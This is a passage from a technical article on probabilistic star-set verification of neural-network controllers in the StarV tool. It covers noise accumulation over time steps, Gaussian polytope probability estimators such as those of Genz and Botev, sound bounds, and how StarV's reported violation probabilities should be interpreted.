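The probabilities add up to 0.9919, which is 0.9973³, the input mass of three variables. The covariance matrix is still the identity, but within a star the initial state and the first disturbance are no longer independent. In the second row, for example, x(0) = 0.5 is possible only if w(0) is −2.5 or lower. The probability of such a star is an integral over a wedge and cannot be computed by multiplying separate probabilities for x(0) and w(0).

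Suppose x(2) ≥ 0.5 is unsafe. The largest values of x(2) on the four stars are 1.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.3, so only the first star can reach the unsafe region. A violation requires 5x(0) + w(0) + 2w(1) ≥ 10, which has probability 0.032 with the cuts and 0.034 without them. If the initial state were the only random quantity, x(2) would be 0.25x(0) on the positive side and the uncut probability would be 0.023.

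Reusing one disturbance variable at every step would also produce a wrong answer. The two disturbances would always be equal and could never cancel, so the condition would become 5x(0) + 3w ≥ 10 and the uncut probability would rise to 0.043.

Since x(0), x(1) and x(2) are all affine functions of the same three variables, each final star describes whole trajectories as well as final states. This is necessary for checking requirements that cover several steps. Without the cuts, x(1) ≥ 0.5 has probability 0.163 and x(2) ≥ 0.5 has probability 0.034. These probabilities sum to 0.197, but the probability that at least one occurs is only 0.164, because a state above 0.5 at the second step was almost always above it at the first.

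### How many variables and how many stars

If the initial state has m variables and each step brings q disturbance variables and r sensor errors, the stars after T steps have

m + (q + r)T

variables. In the cruise-control model of Tran and colleagues, four initial quantities are uncertain, namely the positions and speeds of the two cars. Suppose that one disturbance acts on each car at every step and that the radar makes two errors, one in distance and one in relative speed. After 50 steps the stars have 4 + 4 × 50 = 204 variables. Without fresh noise they would still have four. Unlike extra layers in the network, extra steps with fresh noise therefore raise the dimension of the integral for Pr(Cα ≤ d).

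If the noise were untruncated and the loop purely linear, one could merge all the old disturbances into a few variables, because a sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Truncation prevents this, because a sum of truncated Gaussians is not a truncated Gaussian. The splits also prevent it. In the example, w(0) appears in a constraint with x(0), while w(1) does not, so no single variable can replace both disturbances.

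A network with N neurons can split one star into as many as 2ᴺ, and each of these enters the network again at the next step, so the worst case after T steps is 2ᴺᵀ stars. For the cruise controller's 100 neurons and 50 steps, this is 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. The controller's actual number of linear pieces, s, gives a tighter bound. Each step multiplies the number of stars by at most s, however many noise variables there are, because the network receives only the measurements.

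Noise affects how close the number of stars comes to this limit. In the example without noise, the state keeps its sign, so there are two stars after one step and still two after fifty. With noise, a state close to zero can change sign at the next step. Every sequence of signs then has positive probability, so the number of stars is 2ᵀ, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps. Most of these stars have very small probabilities, so a tool that filters can discard them, but it has to account for the resulting error.

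In the braking system, only the initial state varies. The exact method took Tran and colleagues 12 seconds for 5 steps, 163 seconds for 20 and 831 seconds for 50. Ten times as many steps took 67 times as long, which is still far from the worst case. Their faster scheme encloses all the stars in one box at the end of each step and starts the next step from that box. It took 104 seconds for 50 steps, and its error was almost zero for the first 45.

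The box does not work for ProbStars. This is an inference from the definition, like the similar point about the ReLU relaxation. After one step of the noise-free example, the two stars cover 0 to 1.5 and −3 to 0, and each holds half of the probability. The box from −3 to 1.5 contains both stars but does not record how the probability is distributed inside it, so the next step would start without a distribution.

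Other methods avoid accumulating variables. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, treat the same kind of loop, with a discrete-time linear plant, a ReLU controller and fresh Gaussian noise at every step. They divide the state space into convex cells and compute, for each pair of cells, an upper bound on the probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. They find each bound by binary search, using a solver to check whether any state in the first cell could reach the second with at least the trial probability. Multiplying and adding these bounds over the horizon gives an upper bound on the probability of ending in an unsafe cell. Because the noise is integrated out at each step, the problem has the same dimension at step 50 as at step 1, and the noise does not have to be truncated. However, the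 method loses precision because it applies the bound for the worst state in a cell to every state in that cell. In a test with a simulated robot and a controller of 32 neurons, the bounds stayed above the frequency of collisions in about 10,000 simulated runs, but the gap widened as the horizon grew. ProbStars avoid this loss by keeping track of every noise draw, but they need more variables and stars to do so.

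### What the published StarV runs include

The published evidence indicates that StarV's closed-loop results use a random initial state and add no new noise at each step. Tran and colleagues describe no such noise in their paper on the tool, and on his slides Tran writes the cruise-control probability as conditional on the initial set X₀, with no noise term.

The reported probabilities also suggest that the cruise-control run adds no new noise variables at each step. For one requirement, the StarV paper reports a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 after 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. Without rescaling, this probability cannot exceed the input mass. A single disturbance per step, cut at three standard deviations, would bring the input mass below 0.874 after 50 steps, making the reported value impossible. Four independent Gaussians, each cut at 2.5 standard deviations, have an input mass of 0.9512,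 and the cruise-control model has four uncertain initial quantities. This argument does not rule out noise that is uncut or cut very far from the mean, but the paper describes ProbStars as truncated. The inference is strong for this run and weaker for the others, for which the paper gives no comparable figures.

It is less clear whether StarV's code has an operation that adds an independent ProbStar to an existing one. The tool paper does not describe one, and Tran and colleagues list a "Star/ProbStar algebra" as future work, to serve as a foundation for systems with several networks. The operation may still exist, since a tool paper need not mention every function. It would be easy to write because it only has to append generators, constraints and a covariance block, but the computing time for longer horizons would be a harder problem.

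The cruise-control probabilities therefore account only for uncertainty in the cars' initial positions and speeds. They apply when everything afterwards follows the model without disturbance, so they do not cover gusts or radar errors during the manoeuvre.

### Linear plants, and why nonlinear ones break exactness

The recursion requires that the next state be an affine function of the current state and the control. A discrete-time linear plant satisfies this by definition. A continuous-time linear plant, dx/dt = A₀x + B₀u, satisfies it at the sampling instants if the control stays constant between them. Over a control period Δ,

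x(k+1) = e^(A₀Δ) x(k) + (∫ e^(A₀s) ds) B₀ u(k), with s from 0 to Δ,

which is again a fixed matrix times the state plus another fixed matrix times the control. Tran and colleagues obtained their linear cruise-control model in this way, with Δ = 0.1 seconds. The result is exact only at the sampling instants. For NNV they list exact analysis only in discrete time, and an over-approximation for continuous time. StarV's feature list includes linear plants in both discrete and continuous time, but the sequences of ProbStars that it uses for requirements over time come mainly from a feedforward network and a discrete linear plant.

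Friction in the nonlinear cruise-control model is the term −0.0001v² in the equation for the rate of change of a car's acceleration, where v is the car's speed. At 30 metres per second the term equals −0.09, compared with −10 from the braking command of the car in front. The method relies on the state being an affine function of α, and even this small term breaks that form. If v is affine in α, then v² is quadratic in α, and so is the next state.

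A version of the small loop shows what happens at the next split. Let x(1) = x(0) − 0.1x(0)² + 0.1w(0), and let a neuron receive x(1). The neuron is active when

w(0) ≥ x(0)² − 10x(0).

The boundary is a parabola, so no finite list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d describes the region on one side of it. That region still has a well-defined probability, which simulation could estimate. But a linear program can no longer test whether the star is empty, and matrix multiplication can't propagate the star through the next step.

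For nonlinear plants, Tran and colleagues therefore compute an enclosure of the reachable set instead, using the reachability tool CORA. CORA divides each control period into shorter steps, replaces the plant with a linear approximation on each step, and enlarges the set enough to cover the error. The result supports a sound yes-or-no check, but computing probabilities runs into the same problem as with the ReLU relaxation, because the variables that represent the approximation error have no distribution.

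The braking system suggests a way around this for some plants. Tran and colleagues represented the nonlinear relation between braking force, speed and acceleration with the 80-neuron network instead of an equation. The rest of the plant is linear, so the exact algorithm applies to the whole loop. The network still approximates the real brakes, and the exactness proof does not cover the approximation error. Tran and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing the model's trajectories with those of a driving simulator.

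## How the probability of one star is estimated

The proofs about affine maps, ReLU splits and time steps treat Pr(Cα ≤ d) as known, but a tool has to approximate it separately for every star that reaches the unsafe region. The estimator has to work for very small probabilities. For one collision-avoidance network, Tran and colleagues count 80,621 unsafe stars with a total probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per star on average.

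### When a formula exists

Suppose the predicate variables are independent, with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, and the predicate only bounds each one separately, aᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ bᵢ. The polytope is then a box, and its probability is a product with one factor per variable:

Pr(Cα ≤ d) = ∏ᵢ [Φ((bᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)].

Standard software evaluates Φ almost to machine precision, so the probability that the input lies in a box has practically no estimation error. The probability of a single half-space vα ≤ s also has a formula, Φ((s − vμ)/√(vΣvᵀ)), for any covariance Σ.

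Once ReLU splits add slanted constraints to a box, neither formula applies. For the two-neuron network's star with both neurons active, numerical integration along one axis gave the unsafe probability of 0.0281. With five variables, the same approach needs a four-dimensional grid. At 100 points per axis, that is 100 million evaluations for one star, so random sampling becomes attractive.

### Why plain sampling fails

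The simplest estimator draws n values of α from the Gaussian and counts the share that satisfies the constraints. If the true probability is p, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

For p = 0.0281 and 10,000 draws, the relative error is 5.9%. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, 10 billion draws produce one hit on average, and a relative error of 1% requires 10¹⁴ draws. At a million draws per second, those would take about three years for one star.

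The failure is also hard to notice. A run of 10 million draws has a 99.9% chance of producing no hits. The estimate and the standard error computed from the sample are then both zero, so the estimate looks perfectly precise.

### Genz's method

The 2023 paper that introduced ProbStars cites Botev's article on these integrals and two works co-written by Alan Genz. Genz's 1992 method, the default in much statistical software, draws one variable at a time and keeps every draw inside the polytope.

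Assume that α has already been standardised, so that its entries are independent standard normals, and write the constraints as l ≤ Cα ≤ u, with infinite bounds where a constraint has only one side. The vector Cα has covariance matrix CCᵀ. A Cholesky factorisation writes this matrix as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, meaning that all its entries above the diagonal are zero. Cα therefore has the same distribution as Lx, where x is another vector of independent standard normals. The first constraint now contains only x₁, the second only x₁ and x₂, and so on. The algorithm, as Botev sets it out, works as follows:

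1. Divide the first row's bounds by L₁₁. This gives an interval for x₁. Record the probability that a standard normal variable falls into it.
2. Draw x₁ from the standard normal distribution cut to that interval.
3. Insert x₁ into the second row. What remains is an interval for x₂, from (l₂ − L₂₁x₁)/L₂₂ to (u₂ − L₂₁x₁)/L₂₂. Record its probability and draw x₂ from it.
4. Continue in this way. The last variable needs only the probability of its interval, not a draw.
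5. Multiply the recorded probabilities. The product is the weight of this draw.

The estimate is the average weight over many draws. It is unbiased, which means that its expected value is exactly the true probability.

In the two-neuron network, the unsafe part of the star with both neurons active is the region where α₁ lies between 1 and 3 and α₂ lies between 2.5 − α₁ and 3. The first factor of each weight is always Φ(3) − Φ(1) = 0.157. If the draw is α₁ = 1.5, then α₂ must lie between 1 and 3, so the second factor is also 0.157 and the weight is 0.025. If the draw is α₁ = 2, the second factor is 0.307 and the weight is 0.048. All weights lie between 0.010 and 0.109. Their relative standard deviation is 67%, compared with 589% for the zeros and ones of plain sampling, so plain sampling needs about 77 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

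### Botev's tilting

The weights still vary because Genz's method samples each variable without regard to later constraints. In the example, most draws of α₁ land close to 1, where α₂ has little room. The few draws close to 3 have weights up to ten times as large. For rare events in many dimensions, a few draws can account for nearly all of the average. Botev warns that the standard error computed from a sample can then be very small while the true error is huge, because the sample may contain none of these high-weight draws.

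His remedy is to shift the distribution of each draw. Instead of a standard normal, x_k comes from a normal distribution with mean τ_k and variance 1, cut to the same interval [a_k, b_k] as before. This is exponential tilting, and the numbers τ_k are the tilts. Shifting the draws would bias the average, so each weight needs a correction. The logarithm of the corrected weight is

ψ(x, τ) = Σ_k [ τ_k²/2 − τ_k x_k + ln(Φ(b_k − τ_k) − Φ(a_k − τ_k)) ],

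where a_k and b_k depend on the variables drawn earlier. Setting every τ_k to zero gives Genz's method again. Any choice of tilts gives an unbiased estimate, but a poor choice gives a wide spread of weights.

Botev selects the tilts by solving

min over τ of max over x of ψ(x, τ),

so that the largest possible weight is as small as possible. Such problems can be hard because a search may end at a local maximum. Here ψ is concave in x and convex in τ, which guarantees a unique solution. The solution is a saddle point, where ψ is highest in the x directions and lowest in the τ directions. In Botev's experience, it is almost always enough to set all the derivatives to zero and solve the equations with a standard root-finder. Otherwise a constrained convex solver finds it. The program then draws from the tilted distribution and averages exp(ψ).

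For the example, the best tilt for α₁ is about 1.30, and the largest weight occurs at α₁ = 1.80. Numerical integration gives the following comparison for the true value of 0.0281:

| Method | Value returned by one draw | Relative standard deviation of one draw | Relative error with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 or 1 | 589% | 5.9% |
| Genz | 0.010 to 0.109 | 67% | 0.67% |
| Genz with Botev's tilting | 0.019 to 0.031 | 10% | 0.10% |

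Tilting's advantage over Genz's method grows for small probabilities. In one of Botev's tests, a 20-dimensional box had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹². With 10,000 points, the estimated relative error was 0.004% with tilting and 0.23% with Genz's method. In another test, Botev integrated over the region where 100 correlated variables all exceed 1, for 100 random correlation matrices. The median error was 0.077% with tilting and 26% with Genz's method, which reached 99% in the worst case. Tilting made a run of this size only about 20% slower.

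Both methods used quasi-random points in these tests. These points fill the space more evenly than random ones, and the estimate's error usually falls faster as n grows. Because the points are not random, the program repeats the calculation with 12 random shifts of the point set and estimates the error from the spread of the results.

Suppose the constraints have the form X ≥ γl, with all entries of l positive. As γ grows, the region moves into the tail and its probability tends to zero. Botev also proves that the relative error of the tilted estimator then tends to zero, except for special covariance matrices, where it stays bounded. With Genz's method, the variance divided by the squared probability can grow roughly exponentially in γ². The theorem assumes a fixed number of variables. Tilting eventually fails too as that number grows, and Botev considers it generally reliable up to about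 100 variables. The collision-avoidance networks have five, but a cruise-control loop with fresh noise at each of 50 steps would have 204.

### More constraints than variables

Botev states the problem for m linear constraints on d variables and requires the constraint matrix to have rank m, so its rows must be linearly independent and m cannot exceed d. According to its help page, *mvNcdf*, a function in the R package that implements his method, also requires a full-rank matrix.

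ProbStars violate this condition almost immediately. An input star with five variables has five rows if each row stores a lower and an upper bound, and the first ReLU split adds a sixth. After six layers of 50 neurons, a star can have up to 305 rows in five variables. The vector Cα then has 305 entries, all linear combinations of the same five random variables, so its covariance matrix is singular.

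The worked example already has this problem. Its three rows bound α₁, α₂ and α₁ + α₂, and the covariance matrix of these three quantities is

| | α₁ | α₂ | α₁ + α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α₁ + α₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The covariance matrix has determinant zero and its Cholesky factor has L₃₃ = 0, so the third step of Genz's method would divide by zero. The probability is still well defined, and there are several ways to change the algorithm to compute it.

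One way to handle surplus rows is to treat each as a test. After drawing α₁ and α₂ within their own bounds, the program checks whether their sum is at least 2.5 and sets the weight to zero if it is not. The estimate stays unbiased, but about three draws in four fail the test, and the relative standard deviation rises from 67% to 169%. With hundreds of surplus rows, almost every draw may fail, which is the same problem that plain sampling has.

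The calculation above used a better method. Once all variables but the last are known, every remaining constraint is a bound on the last variable, so the program can take the tightest lower and upper bounds. This also works with tilting, because the logarithm of the interval's probability is still concave. However, the surplus constraints affect only the last of the five variables, so the first four may be drawn where the interval for the fifth is empty. Such a draw has weight zero.

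A program can also remove redundant rows first. In the example, α₂ ≥ −0.5 follows from α₁ ≤ 3 and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2.5, and a linear program detects this. But removing rows does not always solve the problem, since even a triangle in the plane has sides in three different directions.

The riskiest repair, and the easiest to code, is to add a small number ε to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. This makes the matrix invertible, but it amounts to adding independent noise with variance ε to every constraint. The program then computes the probability of a slightly different event, and taking more samples does not correct the error. The error is negligible for large stars but can be severe for thin ones. For example, a degenerate star whose predicate contains α₁ ≥ 0 and α₁ ≤ 0 as separate rows has a true probability of zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the computed value is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 20 times the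 total that StarV reports for all 80,621 unsafe stars.

### StarV's estimator

The publications about StarV do not establish which of these methods the tool uses. Tran and colleagues write that it "precisely estimates" the violation probability and that exact verification computes the "precise probability". They name no estimator, number of samples or error estimate, and their paper on the tool cites neither Botev nor Genz. Tran's slides reproduce Botev's density almost symbol for symbol, with m constraints and k variables, but omit the condition on the rank. The similarity suggests that StarV follows Botev's approach, but it does not show how the tool handles surplus constraints.

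StarV's listed dependencies do not show which algorithm it uses to estimate the probability. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the code repository, *V2A2 / StarV*, lists 11 required Python packages, none of them dedicated to Gaussian probabilities. One is SciPy, a general scientific library. Its multivariate normal routine uses MVNDST, an implementation of Genz's method, according to a rival library's documentation on GitHub. StarV could call that routine or contain its own version of Botev's algorithm, which needs only ordinary numerical functions.

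The published results offer some indirect evidence of accuracy. The 0.986574 for the network on which every output violates the property is a sum over 500 stars, and it matches the input mass to all six decimals. If the tool adds the estimates without adjustment, their combined error is below one part in a million. The estimates for the large stars, which determine such a sum, would then be very accurate. But the total would also match if StarV capped it at the input mass, and an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in each small star would be too small to see in the sum.

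The running time limits how much computation could have gone into each star. The network with 80,621 unsafe stars took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores, or at most 0.26 core-seconds per unsafe star, including the time to compute the stars. That is enough for many thousands of draws in five variables, so the running time is consistent with any of the sampling methods, and the sample size can't be inferred from it.

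According to RDocumentation, *mvNcdf* uses 100,000 samples by default and returns the estimated probability, its estimated relative error, and a deterministic upper bound. Publishing the same three numbers for StarV's stars would resolve most of the open questions about its accuracy.

### An upper bound from the saddle point

The deterministic bound comes from the same calculation as the tilts. The true probability p is the expected weight, and an expected value cannot exceed the largest possible value. At the saddle point (x*, τ*), the largest weight is exp(ψ(x*, τ*)), so

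p ≤ exp(ψ(x*, τ*)).

Botev confirms this. The bound contains no random numbers and holds before the program draws any samples. In the worked example, it is 0.0309, which is 10% above the true value of 0.0281.

The tightness of the upper bound depends on the shape of the region and the number of variables. In Botev's tests on boxes, the bound exceeded the estimated probability by about 1% in one case with five variables and by 17% in one with 20. It was 2.3 times the estimate with 100 variables and eight times with 250. Botev also derives a deterministic lower bound by a different optimisation. For the 20-variable box with an estimated probability of 1.099 × 10⁻¹², the lower bound is 1.080 × 10⁻¹² and the upper bound is 1.289 × 10⁻¹².

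Adding the upper bounds for individual stars gives an upper bound for the whole network. If the bounds were as tight for the five-variable stars as for Botev's five-variable box, a sound upper bound on the total would be only a few per cent too high. Stars with many slanted constraints could have looser bounds, and nobody appears to have published the comparison. A tool would also have to allow for rounding and for the optimiser's tolerance, since a maximum that is slightly too low could put the bound below the true value.

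StarV's published results don't appear to use this bound. For the exact run with 80,621 unsafe stars, Tran and colleagues list both the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability as 9.07123 × 10⁻⁶. Adding up saddle-point bounds would have made the upper figure larger than the lower. The reported bounds also omit sampling error, so the interval has zero width even though both ends are numerical approximations.

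### Confidence statements and sound bounds

A sampling program can report an interval with 95% confidence, which means that the interval contains the true value in at least 95% of runs. A sound bound holds in every run. The confidence can approach 100%, but no number of samples makes the interval a sound bound.

The usual interval is the average weight plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its 95% is itself approximate, because it relies on the average being nearly Gaussian and on the sample giving a fair picture of the variation. Plain sampling without any hits violates both conditions. Botev obtains an interval with guaranteed confidence from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each weight lie within known limits. With weights between 0 and the saddle-point value M, an interval of half-width ε with confidence 1 − δ needs

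n = ln(2/δ) M²/(2ε²)

draws. For the worked example, M = 0.0309. A 95% interval of ±0.0003 takes about 20,000 draws, whereas plain sampling, with M = 1, would need about 20 million.

Papers on neural networks report both kinds of result, and their vocabulary can mislead. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, which presents the tool PROVERO, describes algorithms "proven to be sound" that decide "with user-specified confidence" whether a property holds for less than a chosen share of inputs. The proof establishes only that level of confidence, so a small chance of a wrong answer remains. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, by Converse, Filieri and colleagues, notes that statistical methods can give only probabilistic guarantees on the quality of their results.

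By contrast, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability and refines them step by step. The algorithm divides the input space into regions and uses linear relaxations of the network to try to prove each region entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The lower bound is the total probability of the regions proved unsafe, and the upper bound also includes the undecided regions. If the regions are boxes and the inputs are independent, the product formula gives each region's probability without sampling. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the undecided regions, and dividing them further can reduce it.

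If each of 80,621 stars has an interval with exactly 95% confidence, about 4,000 of the intervals will miss the true value. For 95% confidence that all of them are correct at once, each may fail with a probability δ of only 0.05/80,621, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. About four times as many draws per star are enough to achieve this, because δ enters Hoeffding's formula only through a logarithm.

### Adding up thousands of stars

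The violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all unsafe stars, so the errors in their estimates add up too. The effect of these errors depends more on whether they are random or shared across stars, and whether they scale with each star's probability, than on their size.

Suppose each star has probability pᵢ and its estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation r·pᵢ. The standard deviation of the total is then r√(Σpᵢ²). With N equally likely stars, the relative error of the total is r/√N, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. For r = 1% and 80,621 stars, this is 0.0035%. If one star holds half of the total probability, the relative error is at least r/2, however many other stars there are.

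The cancellation requires independent errors. A program that uses the same quasi-random points or the same seed for every star may overestimate many of their probabilities at once. Even then, if each estimate is off by at most 1% of its own value, the total is off by at most 1%, however large N is.

A fixed error in each star is far more dangerous, because N stars that are all off by δ in the same direction produce a total error of Nδ. For 80,621 stars, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in each adds up to 8 × 10⁻⁶, almost as much as the whole reported probability. That would account for nearly all of the gap between StarV's total and the lower figure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ that Tran and colleagues found by plain sampling, although nothing they publish shows that the tool has such an error.

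Fixed errors can come from the ε on the diagonal of a covariance matrix, or from a routine that stops when its absolute error looks small enough. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is good enough for a star of probability 0.1 but useless for one of probability 10⁻¹⁰. So the agreement with MVNDST to three to five decimal places, reported by the developers of the library on GitHub, does not show that the library is accurate for rare events. The library can also output logarithms of probabilities, which can be more accurate when the probabilities are close to zero.

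The total can also be too low, by up to N times some floor, if a program rounds every estimate below that floor to zero. Botev cites statisticians who omit values of 10⁻⁶ or less to avoid numerical problems with Genz's method. In this network, that rule would remove every star of average probability.

Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate for each star, but the total can still be useless. Suppose the true total were 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and a program drew 100,000 fresh values for each of the 80,621 stars and counted hits. It would make eight billion draws and average 0.9 hits. It would have a 40% chance of finding none and reporting zero, and otherwise it would report 10⁻⁵ or a multiple of it.

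## What the reported probability guarantees

Even if the estimates for every star were exact, the reported violation probability could differ from the probability under the untruncated Gaussian. The analysis covers only draws of α within the truncation bounds, and a run with filtering skips some of those. The difference is at most the total probability of the omitted draws.

### An interval for the uncut Gaussian

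Every draw from the uncut Gaussian belongs to one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- T, the tail mass: the draw lies outside the cuts.
- F, the filtered mass: the draw lies in a star that the algorithm dropped.
- S, the safe mass: the draw lies in a final star and leads to a safe output.
- U, the unsafe mass: the draw lies in a final star and leads to an unsafe output.

The four add up to one. Let P be the violation probability under the uncut Gaussian. The draws counted in U all lead to a violation and those in S never do. The analysis has not determined what happens to the draws in F and T, so they could all be safe or all be unsafe. Hence

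U ≤ P ≤ U + F + T.

For the two-neuron network, U = 0.0831 and T = 0.0054. Without filtering, F = 0, so P lies between 0.0831 and 0.0885. The actual value is 0.0858, because about half of the tail draws are unsafe. The output exceeds the limit whenever α₁ or α₂ is above 3, but hardly ever when one of them is below −3.

In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues report five figures that correspond to these terms:

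| StarV output | Meaning | Network with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| US-Prob-LB, lower bound | U | 0.0831 |
| US-Prob-UB, upper bound | U + F | 0.0831 |
| US-Prob-Min, minimum over the infinite input space | U | 0.0831 |
| US-Prob-Max, maximum over the infinite input space | U + F + T | 0.0885 |
| I-Prob, input probability | 1 − T | 0.9946 |

The lower and upper bounds apply only to draws within the cuts, while the minimum and maximum apply to the uncut Gaussian. The published figures fit these formulas. For the network with 80,621 unsafe stars, U is about 0.000009 and T is 0.013426, which add up to the maximum of 0.013435 that StarV reports. Almost all of that maximum comes from the tail. The results therefore show only that the violation probability under the uncut Gaussian is between nine in a million and 1.3%.

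### Rescaled and unrescaled results

Without filtering, dividing U by the input mass 1 − T gives r, the violation probability for draws known to lie within the cuts. In the small network, r = 0.0836. If t is the share of tail draws that lead to a violation, then

P = (1 − T) r + T t.

The rescaled value r is therefore below P when violations are more common in the tail than inside the cuts, and above P when they are less common, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on P. In the small network, t is about 0.5, so r is too low. If the requirement failed only for draws near the centre, t would be zero and r would be too high.

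Rescaling is right when the quantity cannot leave the bounds. *The Truncated Normal Distribution* (Burkardt, 2014) describes the normal distribution's positive density at every value as a drawback. If a distance sensor can only return readings from a fixed range, the truncated and rescaled distribution may be the better model. T is then not an error, and the violation probability lies between U/(1 − T) and (U + F)/(1 − T).

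Without rescaling and filtering, the probabilities of satisfying and violating a requirement add up to 1 − T instead of 1, so the cruise controller's satisfaction probability of 0.9512 does not imply a violation probability of 4.9%. If the four initial quantities are cut at 2.5 standard deviations, as they appear to be in the figure, all the missing probability is tail mass. In that case, the run found no violation within the cuts, and the satisfaction probability for the uncut Gaussian lies between 0.9512 and 1.

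### Filtering step by step

StarV's approximate mode drops unlikely stars as they pass through the layers. For a threshold θ, the accounting works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each star in the list.
2. If it is below θ, delete the star and add its probability to F.
3. Send the remaining stars through the next layer and repeat the test.
4. After the last layer, add up the unsafe parts of the remaining stars to get U, and report U and U + F.

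The algorithm has to record the dropped star's whole probability because it doesn't determine which of the star's draws would have been unsafe. No draw is counted twice, since a dropped star has no descendants.

With θ = 0.05, the algorithm drops only the two-neuron network's star in which just the first neuron is active. This star has probability 0.0483, so the interval for draws within the cuts widens from the single value 0.0831 to 0.0831–0.1314. With θ = 0.12, the algorithm also drops the star in which both neurons are active. U then falls to 0.0550, F rises to 0.1569, and the interval becomes 0.0550–0.2119. If the algorithm tests after every neuron, θ = 0.16 gives the same interval with less computation, because it removes the parent of these two stars before the second split.

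The threshold limits the probability of each dropped star but not the total probability of all dropped stars. For the network with 80,621 unsafe stars, Tran and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.0538 with θ = 10⁻⁵, so the filtered mass must come from at least 5,383 stars. The tool could control the error more directly by dropping the least likely stars only as long as F stays below a limit set by the user.

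Filtering also changes what a yes-or-no answer means, because the remaining stars no longer cover the reachable set. If none of them is unsafe, then U = 0, but the system may still be able to violate the requirement through a dropped star. The StarV paper calls the filtering mode over-approximate, but only the upper probability bound is an over-approximation.

### Why the recorded mass needs an upper bound

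Dropping the wrong star only widens the interval, but recording too little probability mass for a dropped star can make the interval exclude the true value. Suppose the algorithm drops the star with both neurons active, whose true probability is 0.1086, but records only 0.02 for it. It then reports 0.0550–0.0750, which is below the true value of 0.0831.

Random errors in the estimates tend to lower F, even if each estimator is unbiased, because a star near the threshold is more likely to be dropped when its estimate is too low. If many stars have a true probability of exactly θ and their estimation errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10%, the algorithm drops about half of them and records their mass as 8% too low on average. Re-estimating a star's probability after deciding to drop it removes this bias, but the result is still an estimate.

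A sound interval requires an upper bound on the probability of every dropped star. The bound that takes the least computation uses a single row of the predicate. The star lies inside the half-space that the row describes, and the half-space's probability has a formula. For the star with only the first neuron active, the row α₁ ≥ 1 gives a bound of 0.159, while the true probability is 0.0483. A box around the star often gives a tighter bound but requires solving two linear programs per variable. Botev's saddle-point bound is another option, and none of the three requires random draws.

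On one collision-avoidance network in the StarV paper, every output violates the property, so U + F must equal the input mass of 0.986574. The filtered run gives an interval of 0.984972–0.985307, whose upper end is about 0.0013 below this value. The algorithm may have failed to record some dropped mass, or the estimates may have been too low.

The 2023 results for the same network also conflict. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda list an unfiltered value of 0.976871 and a filtered interval of 0.9801–0.9804. Filtering removes stars, so it cannot raise the total probability, yet the filtered lower bound is about 0.0032 higher than the unfiltered value. At least one of the two results must therefore contain an estimation error of about 0.0016 or more.

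### What testing every star costs

Without filtering, the tool has to estimate probabilities only for the unsafe parts of the final stars. Filtering also requires the probability of every intermediate star, including those that turn out to be safe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this "may be costly".

If every split produces two stars, a run that ends with n stars has made n − 1 splits, so testing both halves each time takes 2(n − 1) probability estimates. The tool could instead estimate one half's probability and subtract it from the parent's, but if the other half is unlikely, the two numbers are nearly equal and their small difference has a large relative error. Testing once per layer takes fewer estimates but lets unlikely stars split further before the algorithm removes them.

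Filtering saves time only if it prevents enough later splits. In the 2023 results that Goubault and colleagues list, filtering shortened one run from 1,424 to 207 seconds but lengthened another from 3.6 to 4.7 seconds.

### How the tail grows in a loop

If n independent variables are each cut at a standard deviations, the input mass is

1 − T = (2Φ(a) − 1)ⁿ.

A loop with four uncertain initial quantities and two noise variables at each of 50 steps has 104 variables. Cutting each variable at three standard deviations leaves an input mass of only 0.75. The upper end of the interval for P is then at least 0.25, even if the controller never violates the requirement within the cuts. The table gives the tail mass for different cuts and numbers of variables. The 204-variable case has four noise variables per step.

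| Cut in standard deviations | 4 variables | 104 variables | 204 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.245 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | 0.0066 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.0000023 | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

For correlated variables the formula does not hold, but T is still at most 2n(1 − Φ(a)), because the probability that at least one variable leaves its bounds cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Under this bound, the cut needed to keep T below one in a million grows slowly with the number of variables, from about 5.74 standard deviations for 104 variables to about 6.47 for 10,000.

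Wider cuts require more computation, because more neurons can then have inputs of either sign. Suppose a neuron receives α − 4, where α is standard normal. With a cut at 3, the neuron is always off, so the star does not split. With a cut at 5, the star splits, and the positive part has a probability of only 0.00003. The algorithm must still propagate that part through all the remaining layers and steps, where it may split again. If a filter drops it, its probability mass only moves from T to F.

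Each variable can have its own cuts. Wide cuts on noise that hardly affects the network's input add little computation, because such noise seldom changes a neuron's sign.

Filtering in a loop can count some draws in both F and T. For example, the probability of a star dropped at step 10 includes draws whose noise falls outside the cuts at step 20. The double counting makes the upper end slightly too high, but still sound. If the later noise is independent, the tool can remove the overlap by multiplying the dropped star's probability by the input mass of the remaining noise variables.

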